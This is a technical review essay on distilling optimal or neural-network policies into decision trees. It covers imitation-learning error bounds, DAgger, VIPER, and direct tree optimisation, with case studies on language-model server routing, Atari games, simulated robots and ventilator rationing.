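Researchers have studied this mostly in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's decisions. Fitting a surrogate tree is a form of imitation learning in which the expert is the optimal policy. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the states the expert visits and trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each.

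Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from this method can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in a run. Write $J$ for the expected total cost of a run of $H$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ for the share of steps in which the copy would choose a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result,

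$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + H^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the copy can make a mistake. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same states as the expert, so the probability of any mistake during the run is at most $H\varepsilon$. The other factor comes from the steps after a mistake, when the copy may be in states its training did not cover and can perform as badly as possible at every remaining step.

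The bound applies to runs of fixed length with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Here $\varepsilon$ is the true error rate on the expert's states, which may be higher than the error rate on the training examples. The bound holds regardless of how the copy was fitted, so it covers trees.

Changing the corridor's payoffs shows that the bound is also tight. Suppose the only bend is in cell 1, and each step has cost 0 while the robot is on course and cost 1 from the moment it hits a wall until step 100. "Always forward" still has an error rate of 1% on the optimal policy's states, but its total cost is now 100, which is exactly $100^2 \times 0.01$.

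Ross and colleagues cite another example, by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses its own last prediction as input. Suppose it makes a mistake 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. Kääriäinen's formula then gives an average of about 0.5 mistakes in a sequence of 10 items, and about 29 in a sequence of 100. If errors didn't carry over, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

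The quadratic bound is a weak guarantee for surrogate trees. A run of 100 steps has a total cost of at most 100, so the bound is informative only if fidelity on the optimal policy's states is above 99%. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 1 would require fidelity of at least 99.99%, or 99.9999% for a run of 1,000 steps. Few people would test a tree on enough states to establish fidelity that high.

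Many problems are far more forgiving than this worst case. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, which follows directly from the performance difference lemma. Measure $\varepsilon$ on the states that the copy itself visits, and let $u$ be the largest gap for any action in any state that the copy can reach. The copy then makes $H\varepsilon$ mistakes on average, each costing at most $u$, so

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u H \varepsilon.$$

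If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the run is, and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Mistakes in the five-state queue do little damage because the queue soon drains or refills afterward. The largest gap between action values in its table is 1.05, for turning a job away when the system is empty, so no tree for that queue can lose more than 1.05 per discounted mistake. An analyst with a solved table can therefore get a rough idea of the danger before fitting a tree by looking for the largest gaps.

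### Training on the tree's own states

The second bound needs a low error rate on the copy's own states, but nobody knows which states those are until the copy exists. Ross and colleagues deal with this circularity by alternating between training and running. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the expert, record the states it visits and its action in each, and train a first copy on them.
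2. Run the copy and record the states that it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new copy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, keep the copy that does best on a validation test.

Step 3 is a nuisance when the expert is a person, who has to label situations they didn't get into themselves, but it is trivial with a solved Markov decision process because the table already lists the optimal action for every state.

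Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a kart race on a track floating in space, a simple linear controller learned to steer by imitating a human player. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the player's laps were all much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of training.

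In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller cloned from it had no examples of how to get out when it ended up pressed against one, which happened often. DAgger's controllers eventually reached the same position during training and learned from the actions the expert chose there. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

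In a third experiment, a classifier read handwritten words letter by letter, using each guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%, because each guess affects just a small part of the next input and there was less compounding to remove. The experiments used linear classifiers, so they support compounding as a general explanation but don't measure how much it harms trees.

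DAgger's guarantee has the same form as the second bound, $J(\text{expert}) + uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy of the permitted kind on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. It applies to the best copy in the sequence and requires roughly $uH$ rounds with unlimited data in each, or on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds with a few runs in each. The measure of error used in training must also be strongly convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

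Trees don't meet that last condition, because their predictions change in jumps. Bastani and colleagues note that no known online learning algorithm for trees provides what DAgger's proof needs. Using DAgger with CART is therefore a sensible heuristic that the theorem doesn't cover. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that DAgger remains a standard remedy in robotics.

### Too few leaves

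Even where the theorem applies, $\varepsilon_N$ may be large because no permitted policy can match the expert. This happens in the original corridor if the tree is allowed only one test. The first copy always goes forward and crashes in cell 50. Each round of DAgger then adds one more example of cell 50, labelled "turn", and none from the cells beyond it. After 50 rounds, the examples of cell 50 outnumber those from the 50 cells that follow. CART now returns a tree that goes forward up to cell 49 and turns from cell 50 onwards, so the robot gets round the bend but turns into the wall in cell 51.

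No tree with one test can do better, so more data can't help. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons why a learned policy may perform worse than the expert it imitates: training didn't find the best available policy, there were too few examples, or the learner can't represent the expert's policy. They call the third misspecification, and neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove it. An analyst who limits a tree's size to keep it readable accepts misspecification, unless the optimal policy fits in a tree of that size.

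Recent work suggests that misspecification is also the main reason why errors compound. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the learner can represent the expert, the error of a standard form of behaviour cloning doesn't grow with the horizon $H$. The paper also proves that if the learner can't represent the expert, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives used in algorithms like DAgger, may do worse than the best available copy by a factor that grows in proportion to $H$. Better methods exist in principle, but the one the paper analyses is computationally impractical.

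The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support the same conclusion for experts whose copies can see only part of the state. The loss from behaviour cloning depended strongly on the horizon, more than the loss from DAgger did. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with copies that could represent their experts, had found little dependence on the horizon. The paper concludes that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of examples.

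All these results count an action as either matching or not, which suits queues and bandits. With continuous actions, such as forces on a cart, a copy hardly ever matches exactly. Errors can then compound much faster. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites lower bounds showing that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.

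If some mistakes are unavoidable, the tree should make the least harmful ones, but DAgger doesn't distinguish these from the rest. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, imagine a program learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A program trained with DAgger may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately, because this minimizes its disagreements with the expert.

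Their alternative, AggreVaTe, tries out an action, lets the expert finish the run and records the total cost, which gives more information than the expert's label alone. The learner then minimises these costs instead of the number of disagreements. Its objective therefore includes the gaps from the performance difference lemma, which ordinary fidelity leaves out.

### When the optimal action is the wrong label

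A weakness of the costs that AggreVaTe records is that, by the definition of $Q^*$, they assume the expert takes over after the action. A small tree that makes all the decisions has to choose the later actions itself.

For problems with a fixed number of periods, Grand-Clément and colleagues object to the natural shortcut of computing the optimal policy and then fitting a separate tree to each period's decisions. They argue that an action is optimal in one period only if the optimal actions follow in the later ones. If simplifying the later trees changes those actions, copying the earlier action may no longer make sense.

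Take a problem with two decisions. From the start, action A leads to state $x$ and action B leads to state $y$, both at no cost. Two other states, $w_1$ and $w_2$, arise only in runs that begin elsewhere. The second decision is between $a_1$ and $a_2$, at these costs:

| | $x$ | $y$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| $a_2$ | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy chooses A and then $a_1$, at a cost of 0. Suppose the tree for the second decision can have only one leaf, so it must choose the same action in all four states. The optimal action is $a_1$ in $x$ and $a_2$ in the other three, so a copy made by majority chooses $a_2$ everywhere. The copy still chooses A for the first decision, so it takes A and then $a_2$, at a cost of 10.

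An algorithm that works backward, like Grand-Clément and colleagues', makes the second decision first. With equal weight on the four states, $a_1$ has a total cost of 23 and $a_2$ has a total cost of 12, so it also chooses $a_2$. But it then calculates the cost of each first action given that leaf, which is 10 for A and 2 for B, and chooses B.

This still isn't the best that one leaf can do. From this start, A followed by $a_1$ costs 0, as much as the optimal policy. Equal weighting misses it because it counts the high costs of $a_1$ in $w_1$ and $w_2$, which a run from this start never reaches. Fidelity is an even worse guide:

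| Tree policy | Fidelity over the start and the four later states | Cost from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A, then $a_2$ | 80% | 10 |
| B, then $a_2$ | 60% | 2 |
| A, then $a_1$ | 40% | 0 |
| B, then $a_1$ | 20% | 3 |

The policy with the highest fidelity is the most expensive of the four.

Counting only the states that runs reach would solve this version of the problem. The optimal policy goes from the start to $x$, where it takes $a_1$, so a copy trained on that run alone would be perfect. But a tree usually has to serve runs from several starts. Suppose six runs in ten begin elsewhere and arrive in $w_1$ or $w_2$, and the other four begin at the original start. If those four take A and reach $x$, the single leaf should choose $a_2$, whether we count labels or costs. The average cost is then 4, because four runs in ten incur a cost of 10.

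Taking B instead would reduce the average to 0.8. No amount of training on the optimal policy's answers will teach the tree to do this, because the optimal action at the start is A whatever the mix of runs. A's cost of 0 depends on choosing $a_1$ in $x$, which the tree won't do. In the terms of the performance difference lemma, B has a gap of 2 at the start but avoids a gap of 10 one step later.

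Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, which may copy an expert's next move but be unable to carry out the moves that follow. A robot can bring a peg close to a hole, for example, but lack the sense of touch to insert it as a person would.

Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that AggreVaTe can fail in this way. In their example, a driver can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safer one. The expert drives the narrow road quickly and safely, so the recorded costs favour it. If no policy available to the learner can stay on that road, the learner may still choose it and eventually drive off a cliff, even though it could have managed the longer route. An older algorithm, SEARN, was designed to estimate an action's cost by letting the learner's current policy finish the run. In the two-decision problem, with $a_2$ in the leaf, that estimate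 is 10 for A and 2 for B.

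## How much is lost in practice when a tree copies a strong policy?

The corridor and the two-decision problem are extreme cases. In experiments on queues, video games and simulated robots, trees have lost from none to more than half of the original policy's reward. In most of these experiments, the tree copies a neural network, called the teacher. A teacher can play well without being optimal, so the loss is measured relative to the teacher, not to an optimal policy, and is negative when the tree earns more reward than the teacher.

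### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER in 2018 to produce controllers that a computer can check. Proving that a neural network never makes a certain mistake is usually very slow, if it is possible at all. A tree divides the states into regions with simple boundaries, which standard software can handle. VIPER repeats DAgger's loop but chooses the training examples differently. In each round it gives every recorded state the weight $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V$ and $Q$ are the teacher's values. This weight is the expected return lost by taking the worst available action once. VIPER then samples recorded states in proportion to their weights and fits a tree to the sample with CART.

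In the five-state queue, the weight is 1.05 when the system is empty and 0.14 when there are two jobs. If both states are equally common in the records, the empty one appears about seven times as often in the training set. A tree too small to get every state right will therefore tend to get the two-job state wrong, where a mistake does the least harm.

The weight equals the value lost by choosing the wrong action when there are only two, but it can be too high when there are three or more. Suppose one action in a state is disastrous and the other two are about equally good. The state gets a large weight, and the tree may waste tests on separating those two.

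The weights also require action values, but some networks output only a probability for each action. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. A state then gets a large weight when the network gives one of the actions a very low probability, so the weight measures the network's confidence and only indirectly how harmful a mistake would be.

The weighting made trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, the teacher won every point, for a score of 21. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) did the same, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. In a version of cart-pole where the cart must also move to the right, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%.

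Only the cart-pole tree is easy to read. The tree that plays Pong perfectly has 385 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes. Bastani and colleagues accepted trees this large because a computer would check them.

The checking also showed that a tree with no measured loss can still fail. In a simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes survived for the maximum time in all 50 test runs. The software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and misses the ball, while the network doesn't miss. Fifty successful runs can't rule out rare failures, because a controller that fails in 6% of runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through all 50. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and the software proved that the new tree never loses.

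### Congested language-model servers

In queueing control, the teacher can be a policy found by solving a model, as it was for Bravo and Shaposhnik. In *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, Sanabria (2026) models a company that answers queries with large language models and has too few servers at busy times. The company sends some queries to weaker models, which answer faster but fail more often, rather than turning customers away. A dissatisfied user may ask again, which adds to the load, or may give up and perhaps cancel.

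If an answer fails with probability $d$ and a dissatisfied user retries with probability $\rho$, a task takes $1/(1-d\rho)$ attempts on average. In one of Sanabria's examples, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and never fails, while a weak one takes 60 milliseconds and fails 60% of the time. If 80% of dissatisfied users retry, the weak model needs 1.92 attempts per task, or 115 milliseconds. Switching every user to the weak model saves 42% of the electricity but uses 15% more server time, so the queue grows faster during a surge. It is better to switch only the users whose tasks are simple enough for the weak model, and to do so before the surge.

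In the full model, the controller decides each hour which language model serves each of three classes: casual users, specialists and software agents. The cost consists of electricity, memory, lost customers and a penalty that grows with the square of the backlog beyond capacity. At most 5% of attempts may take longer than 300 seconds. Sanabria solved a fluid version of this problem by working backward through the day, with 13 backlog levels for each class, or about 53,000 combinations of hour and backlogs.

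Sanabria then fitted one tree to this policy for each class, with a depth of three and so at most eight leaves. The trees can test the hour, the demand forecast and the backlogs. CART weighted the states by how often the system visits them under the optimised policy. Sanabria gives the objective of the fit as

$$\sum_{t,N,x} \mu(t,N)\,\bigl[Q(t,N,x,T) - Q(t,N,x,a^*)\bigr].$$

Here $t$ is the hour, $N$ the backlogs, $x$ the class and $\mu$ the occupancy. $Q$ is now an expected cost, $T$ is the tree's choice and $a^*$ is the optimised policy's choice.

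This looks like the performance difference lemma, but the lemma requires the tree's own occupancy, and CART still ignores the cost of a mistake when the states have weights. To measure the cost of using the trees, Sanabria let the trees run the servers in a simulation with random arrivals and service times, and repeated the simulated day 30 times for each of five instances:

| Instance | Combinations of models to choose from | Daily cost, optimised policy (million dollars) | Daily cost, trees (million dollars) | Difference |
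|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9.40 | 9.44 | +0.48% |
| OpenAI | 50 | 1.78 | 1.78 | +0.23% |
| Google | 27 | 9.21 | 8.87 | −3.70% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.00% |
| Kimi | 1 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00% |

The trees also met the limit on waiting times in every hour. Each instance uses public figures for the speed, quality and price of real language models, but the customer behaviour is stylised. For example, Sanabria assumes that a dissatisfied software agent retries 98% of the time and a dissatisfied casual user 30% of the time. The dollar amounts are useful for comparing policies on the same instance, but they are weak evidence of what any company spends.

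Two of the five instances are easy tests. Before solving each problem, Sanabria removed any model that was worse than another in both cost and server time for a given class. On the Kimi instance, this left only one option, so each tree is a single leaf. On the DeepSeek instance, the optimised policy keeps the same assignment all day.

On the Google instance, the trees had a lower cost than the policy they copied. This is possible because that policy is optimal only for the fluid version of the problem. Even there it is only approximately optimal, since the solution interpolates between 13 backlog levels. Sanabria suggests that the trees smooth out some of the resulting errors. That is plausible, because the fluid model was least accurate during Google's overnight surge, when the fluid backlog differed from the simulated one by 42.5%. But smoothing could also remove important details of the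 policy.

The OpenAI result is less reassuring than the 0.23% suggests. Sanabria also solved the same fluid problem with a slower but more accurate method, and the resulting policy cost $1.59 million a day in the simulation. The trees cost about 12% more than that policy. Nearly all of this loss came from the approximate solution, which the trees copied faithfully.

### A rule that is wrong for a few hours

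Sanabria compared the trees with simpler rules, some of which are very small trees. "Always use the strongest model", for example, is a tree with one leaf. On the Google instance, this rule matches the optimised policy except around the surge at 3 a.m., so its fidelity over the day is high. But it cost 7.26 billion dollars, about 790 times as much as the optimised policy. As in the corridor with one bend, the usual action is disastrous for a short stretch.

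On the Anthropic instance, a rule that switched everyone to a weaker model when the total backlog crossed a threshold also did badly, costing $992 million, about 105 times as much as the trees. The tree for casual users first tests the demand forecast, so it can switch them before a backlog builds up. These ratios depend heavily on the backlog penalty, which accounts for most of the cost of the bad rules and whose size Sanabria chose. Halving the penalty roughly halves the cost of those rules, but they still cost far more than the trees.

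Relying on a forecast is also risky. In tests that didn't include the trees, Sanabria added errors of about 10% to the Anthropic forecasts. The average cost of the optimised policy rose from 9.4 to 13.5 million dollars, and the policy broke the limit on waiting times in two of 20 trials.

### Fidelity and score in games

Fidelity again predicted the loss poorly in the studies of game-playing networks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports the two Atari results mentioned earlier, a faithful copy that played Ms. Pac-Man badly and an unfaithful tree that slightly outscored its network at RoadRunner.

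Fidelity is low partly because the surrogates had few training examples. The method looks for one borderline state between each pair of actions and labels it with the network's action there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and RoadRunner has 18, so the surrogates had only 36 and 153 examples. Some of RoadRunner's actions probably also have the same effect in many states, so a surrogate that swaps one for another would lose fidelity without scoring lower.

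*ReShap*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, trains on every state the network visits in 1,000 episodes. In RoadRunner, the resulting trees reached 98.9% of one network's score and 102.7% of another's. In Ms. Pac-Man, trees matched two networks almost exactly. The third network in each game took the same action in every state, so copying it was trivial.

Trees did worse in LunarLander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft softly. They earned 81.8%, 55.0% and 45.6% of the scores of the three networks they copied. The third tree agreed with its network in 78.0% of states. A logistic regression agreed with the same network in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of its score. That network was therefore far from optimal, and copying it more faithfully wasn't a sensible goal.

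*ReShap* prints its LunarLander trees cut to a depth of three to keep them legible, but the scores it reports are for the full trees. The shorter, readable trees may play much worse.

### Cutting a tree down to a readable size

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, tracked how the score changes as a tree gets smaller. They began by copying ten networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Some of these trees lost a great deal before any pruning:

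| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander with continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the score on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, two simulated robots that have to run or walk. Ringer and Tokic think 1,024 leaves were probably too few for these tasks. On LunarLander the tree beat its network by 84 points, and they suggest the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. The network's score of 149 also left plenty of room for improvement, since another network scored 262 on the version with continuous controls.

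Their own pruning method counts how often the policy uses each node, removes the least used ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure its score. If the score falls too far, the method undoes the cut and tries removing half as many nodes. This check is necessary because some rarely used nodes are essential, like the test for cell 50 in the corridor.

Scores didn't fall steadily as the trees shrank. On LunarLander with continuous controls, the average was 236 with 1,024 leaves, 137 with 121 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Results varied so much between runs that the improvement from 121 to 32 leaves may be partly luck. Still, the tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's score. An analyst who stopped at 121 leaves might have concluded that the task needs a large tree.

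### What decides the size of the loss

How much is lost seems to depend more on the task than on the choice of surrogate. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made roughly 40,000 copies of expert networks, using linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with slanted splits, and small neural networks. The copies almost always matched the expert on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best imitation method for each group of tasks.

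No kind of copy was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to do best on the simple tasks, and trees on the Atari games. For the games, Kohler and colleagues used the positions of objects on the screen as inputs instead of raw pixels. This may have favoured trees, because a threshold on the position of a ball or an enemy is more likely to be a useful test than a threshold on the brightness of one pixel.

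Robot control is hard for trees because it requires finely graded forces. If each leaf names one fixed action, a tree with 1,024 leaves can choose from at most 1,024 combinations of forces, however many the network uses. Sanabria's controller chose from at most 50 combinations of models and switched between them at most once an hour, so eight leaves per class were enough.

More leaves help, but the percentage lost also depends on the teacher. On half-cheetah, VIPER's tree lost only 4%, while Ringer and Tokic's lost 44%. VIPER's tree had nearly five times as many leaves, but its teacher scored less than half as much as theirs. If the two versions of the task are comparable, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored higher, with 5,023 points against 4,014.

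The loss also depends on how well the system tolerates mistakes. Sanabria tried a version of the Google instance with lighter demand, which left the servers with capacity to spare. The one-leaf tree that always uses the strongest model had cost billions in the main version. In this version it cost only 1% more than the optimised policy and met the limit on waiting times.

Finally, a loss shows up only if the reward includes it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, describes a depth-7 tree that kept a pole upright for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs. One advantage it had over a plain copy was a feature that combined the pole's angle and rotation speed in a weighted sum, which let a single test draw a slanted boundary. Another was that it trained on recoveries from near-falls, because random noise disturbed the network's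 forces during data collection.

The reward was one point for every step that the pole stayed up, so the tree's measured loss was zero. But this tree's force chattered, and the pole rocked between two angles, while the network held it almost still. On a real machine, the chattering would wear out the motor. If the reward had penalized abrupt changes in force, the tree's measured loss would have been greater than zero.

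Bastani and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to prove that a cart-pole tree with a perfect score would bring the pole to rest. Neither the tree nor the network it copied did so. They then copied a classical controller, using a tree with one test and a linear formula for the force in each leaf, so that the force could vary smoothly within a leaf. This tree also earned a perfect score, and they proved, for a close approximation of the physics, that it returns the pole to rest after a small disturbance.

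## Is it better to optimise the tree itself?

Almost every tree described so far imitates another policy. The alternative is to search among small trees for the one that earns the most reward when it makes the decisions. This is easy in the two-decision problem because there are only four possible policies to compare. Larger problems have far too many trees to try. For a robot finding its way through a grid of 125 cells, Vos and Verwer put the number of tree policies of depth 3 at about $10^{14}$.

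### Why the best small tree is hard to find

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that finding the best tree policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard even when there is only a single decision to make. Each state then has a loss for each action, and finding the tree with the lowest loss is the same as fitting a classification tree with weighted errors, which has been known to be hard since 1976.

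Even when a tree's tests are fixed, choosing the actions in its leaves is hard if the policy makes several decisions in sequence. A classifier can take the majority label in each leaf, but a run of a policy can pass through several leaves, so the best action in one depends on the actions in the others. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) prove that choosing the leaf actions is NP-hard even when the only choice at each step is to stop and collect a reward or to carry on.

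An unrestricted policy can be optimal from every starting state at once, but a small tree often can't, because states that share a leaf must share an action. Suppose two states share a leaf, and one action has no penalty in the first state and a penalty of 10 in the second, while the other action does the reverse. The best action for the leaf then depends on which state is more common.

The best tree policy may even need memory of earlier states. In an example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, runs begin in one of two states, equally often. From the first, 90% of runs reach a state where action $a$ has a cost of 10 and action $b$ has a cost of 0. From the second, 90% reach a state where these costs are swapped. The remaining runs reach a state where both actions have a cost of 0. If one leaf covers all three later states, a tree policy that uses only the current state is wrong in 45% of runs,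 for an average cost of 4.5. A policy that can also choose the leaf's action based on where the run began has a cost of 0. An unrestricted policy never needs this memory, because the current state already contains everything relevant. Memory can help a tree policy because a leaf groups several states together, and the history gives some information about which one the system is in.

The best tree policy doesn't need to randomise, at least when each period has its own tree, as in their model. Randomising between two actions in a leaf gives a weighted average of their costs, so always taking the one with the lower cost does at least as well. This argument fails if the same tree is used in every period. Suppose a robot can be in either of two cells that its tree can't tell apart. The exit is to the left of one and to the right of the other, and a wrong move leaves the robot where it is. If the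 tree always prescribes "left", the robot never leaves the second cell, whereas tossing a fair coin before each move gets it out in two tries on average.

### Working backward through a ventilator shortage

Since a tree with a memory would be impractical, Grand-Clément and colleagues compute trees that look only at the current state, one for each period. They begin with the last period and work backward. In period $t$ the algorithm picks the tree that solves

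$$\min_{T} \sum_{s} \Bigl[\, c(s,T(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,T(s))\, v_{t+1}(s') \Bigr],$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $v_{t+1}(s')$ is the expected cost from $s'$ onward under the trees already chosen for later periods. A program that fits classification trees with weighted errors can do this step.

There is still a reason to alternate between fitting and optimising when the optimal policy is already known, because simplifying a later tree changes which earlier actions are good. Grand-Clément and colleagues alternate for this reason, although they could solve their problem without the tree restriction. Sanabria says instead that methods of this type alternate because the optimal policy is unknown while the tree is growing, and fitted the server trees afterwards because that policy was already solved.

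They applied the algorithm to rationing ventilators. Their data cover 807 Covid-19 patients whom hospitals in the Bronx put on ventilators between March and May 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the records show each patient's outcome with one. Of these patients, 543 died and 264 survived.

The model follows one patient, with decisions at intubation and after 48 and 120 hours. The state is the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and whether it is rising or falling. The penalty for a death is 100 times that for a survival, and both rise by 10% with each further period on the ventilator. If the patient was excluded from ventilation, the penalty is a third lower for a death and 50% higher for a survival, which favours withholding ventilators from patients who are likely to die either way. The model represents the ventilator shortage only through these penalties.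 The resulting tree is very simple and excludes patients who score 11 or more at intubation, or 10 or more at a later check.

To test it, the researchers simulated the same surge with fewer ventilators, drawing patients at random from the records. These are the average numbers of deaths with 180 ventilators, if a patient who is refused a ventilator or taken off one has a 99% chance of dying as a result:

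| Rule for rationing | Deaths | Deaths beyond the 543 with no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State's 2015 guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unconstrained policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree saves 8.8 lives compared with the guidelines, and the unconstrained policy saves 14.4, so the tree keeps about 61% of the possible gain. The other 5.6 deaths are the price of a rule that staff can remember. (The true price may be higher, because the unconstrained policy is optimal only for the one-patient model and a better policy for the whole hospital may exist.)

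The guidelines, which experts wrote before the pandemic, are a weak baseline. More than 40% of the patients refused under them at the start would have survived on a ventilator, against 32.7% of all patients, so choosing at random would have been better at that point. The comparison also favours the tree somewhat, because the model and the simulation used data from the same 807 patients, and overfitting is a real danger with so few. When the researchers added age to the model, the new tree excluded 233.5 patients on average instead of 191.7, and more people died. They suggest that splitting the patients into more groups made the estimates for each group less accurate.

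Grand-Clément and colleagues never tested a copied tree, so we can't tell from their study whether optimising the tree did better than copying would have. They call copying the more naive approach and give a good argument for why it could fail, but they also say that it appears hard to prove a performance guarantee for either method. With a tree this simple, a copy might have turned out the same.

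### Searching all trees of a given size

Vos and Verwer did run the comparison. Their method, OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees), describes the decision problem and the tree in a single mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The part that describes the decision problem is standard:

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x(s',a).$$

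Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint requires the expected discounted visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the expected discounted transitions into it.

The 0-or-1 variables describe the tree. Each test must use one feature and one threshold, and each leaf must have one action. Further constraints assign every state to a leaf and set $x(s,a)$ to zero for every action other than that leaf's. The program therefore weights each decision by the tree's own occupancy.

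A commercial solver then searches for the best tree. It keeps the best one found so far, along with an upper limit on the reward any other tree could achieve. When the best tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size does better.

Vos and Verwer tested OMDT against VIPER on 13 problems with trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests. They gave VIPER the exact optimal policy to copy and allowed each method two hours. A score of 0 means as good as acting at random, and 1 means optimal. Six of the problems show the range of results:

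| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT scored at least 0.92 on eight of the 13 problems, so seven tests are often enough to come close to the optimal policy. On the other five it scored between 0.43 and 0.70, but the solver ran out of time on all of them, so better trees of the same size may exist. Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT over VIPER, but three of these are ties, which leaves eight wins and two losses. The losses also come from the time limit, since a finished search would return a tree at least as good as any other of the same size.

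Copying does worst on the frozen lake, where a walker has to cross a grid without falling into holes and often slips sideways on the ice. On the largest lake, the optimal policy often takes the walker through the right-hand side. VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the moves there, but a walker following that tree never gets that far and falls into holes on the left. OMDT used its tree's leaves for the part of the lake that a walker following it crosses.

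In the XOR problem, the states are points on a plane. In the usual version, one action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters and the other is right in the remaining two. Any single cut leaves both sides about evenly mixed, so the gain CART measures is close to zero for every first test, and it chooses a poor one. OMDT's perfect score shows that a small tree can express an optimal policy, so an exact method for fitting classification trees could have copied that policy perfectly. Some of OMDT's advantage over VIPER therefore comes from VIPER's use of CART rather than from copying the policy.

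### When several policies are equally good

Copying a policy can also produce an unnecessarily large tree when actions are equally good. In the corridor where the left and right sides were equally good, an exact copy of one optimal policy needed 100 leaves, while a copy of another needed three. The same problem occurs in real benchmarks. The program dtControl copies a given policy exactly into a tree, with no limit on the tree's size. Its tree for the 125-cell navigation problem has 68 tests, while Vos and Verwer found one with seven that performs equally well.

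In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a small tree can express a particular policy from how well any small tree can perform. The standard solver Storm is not designed to find policies with small trees. For one problem, it returned an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 can express, although a tree of depth 2 expresses a different optimal policy.

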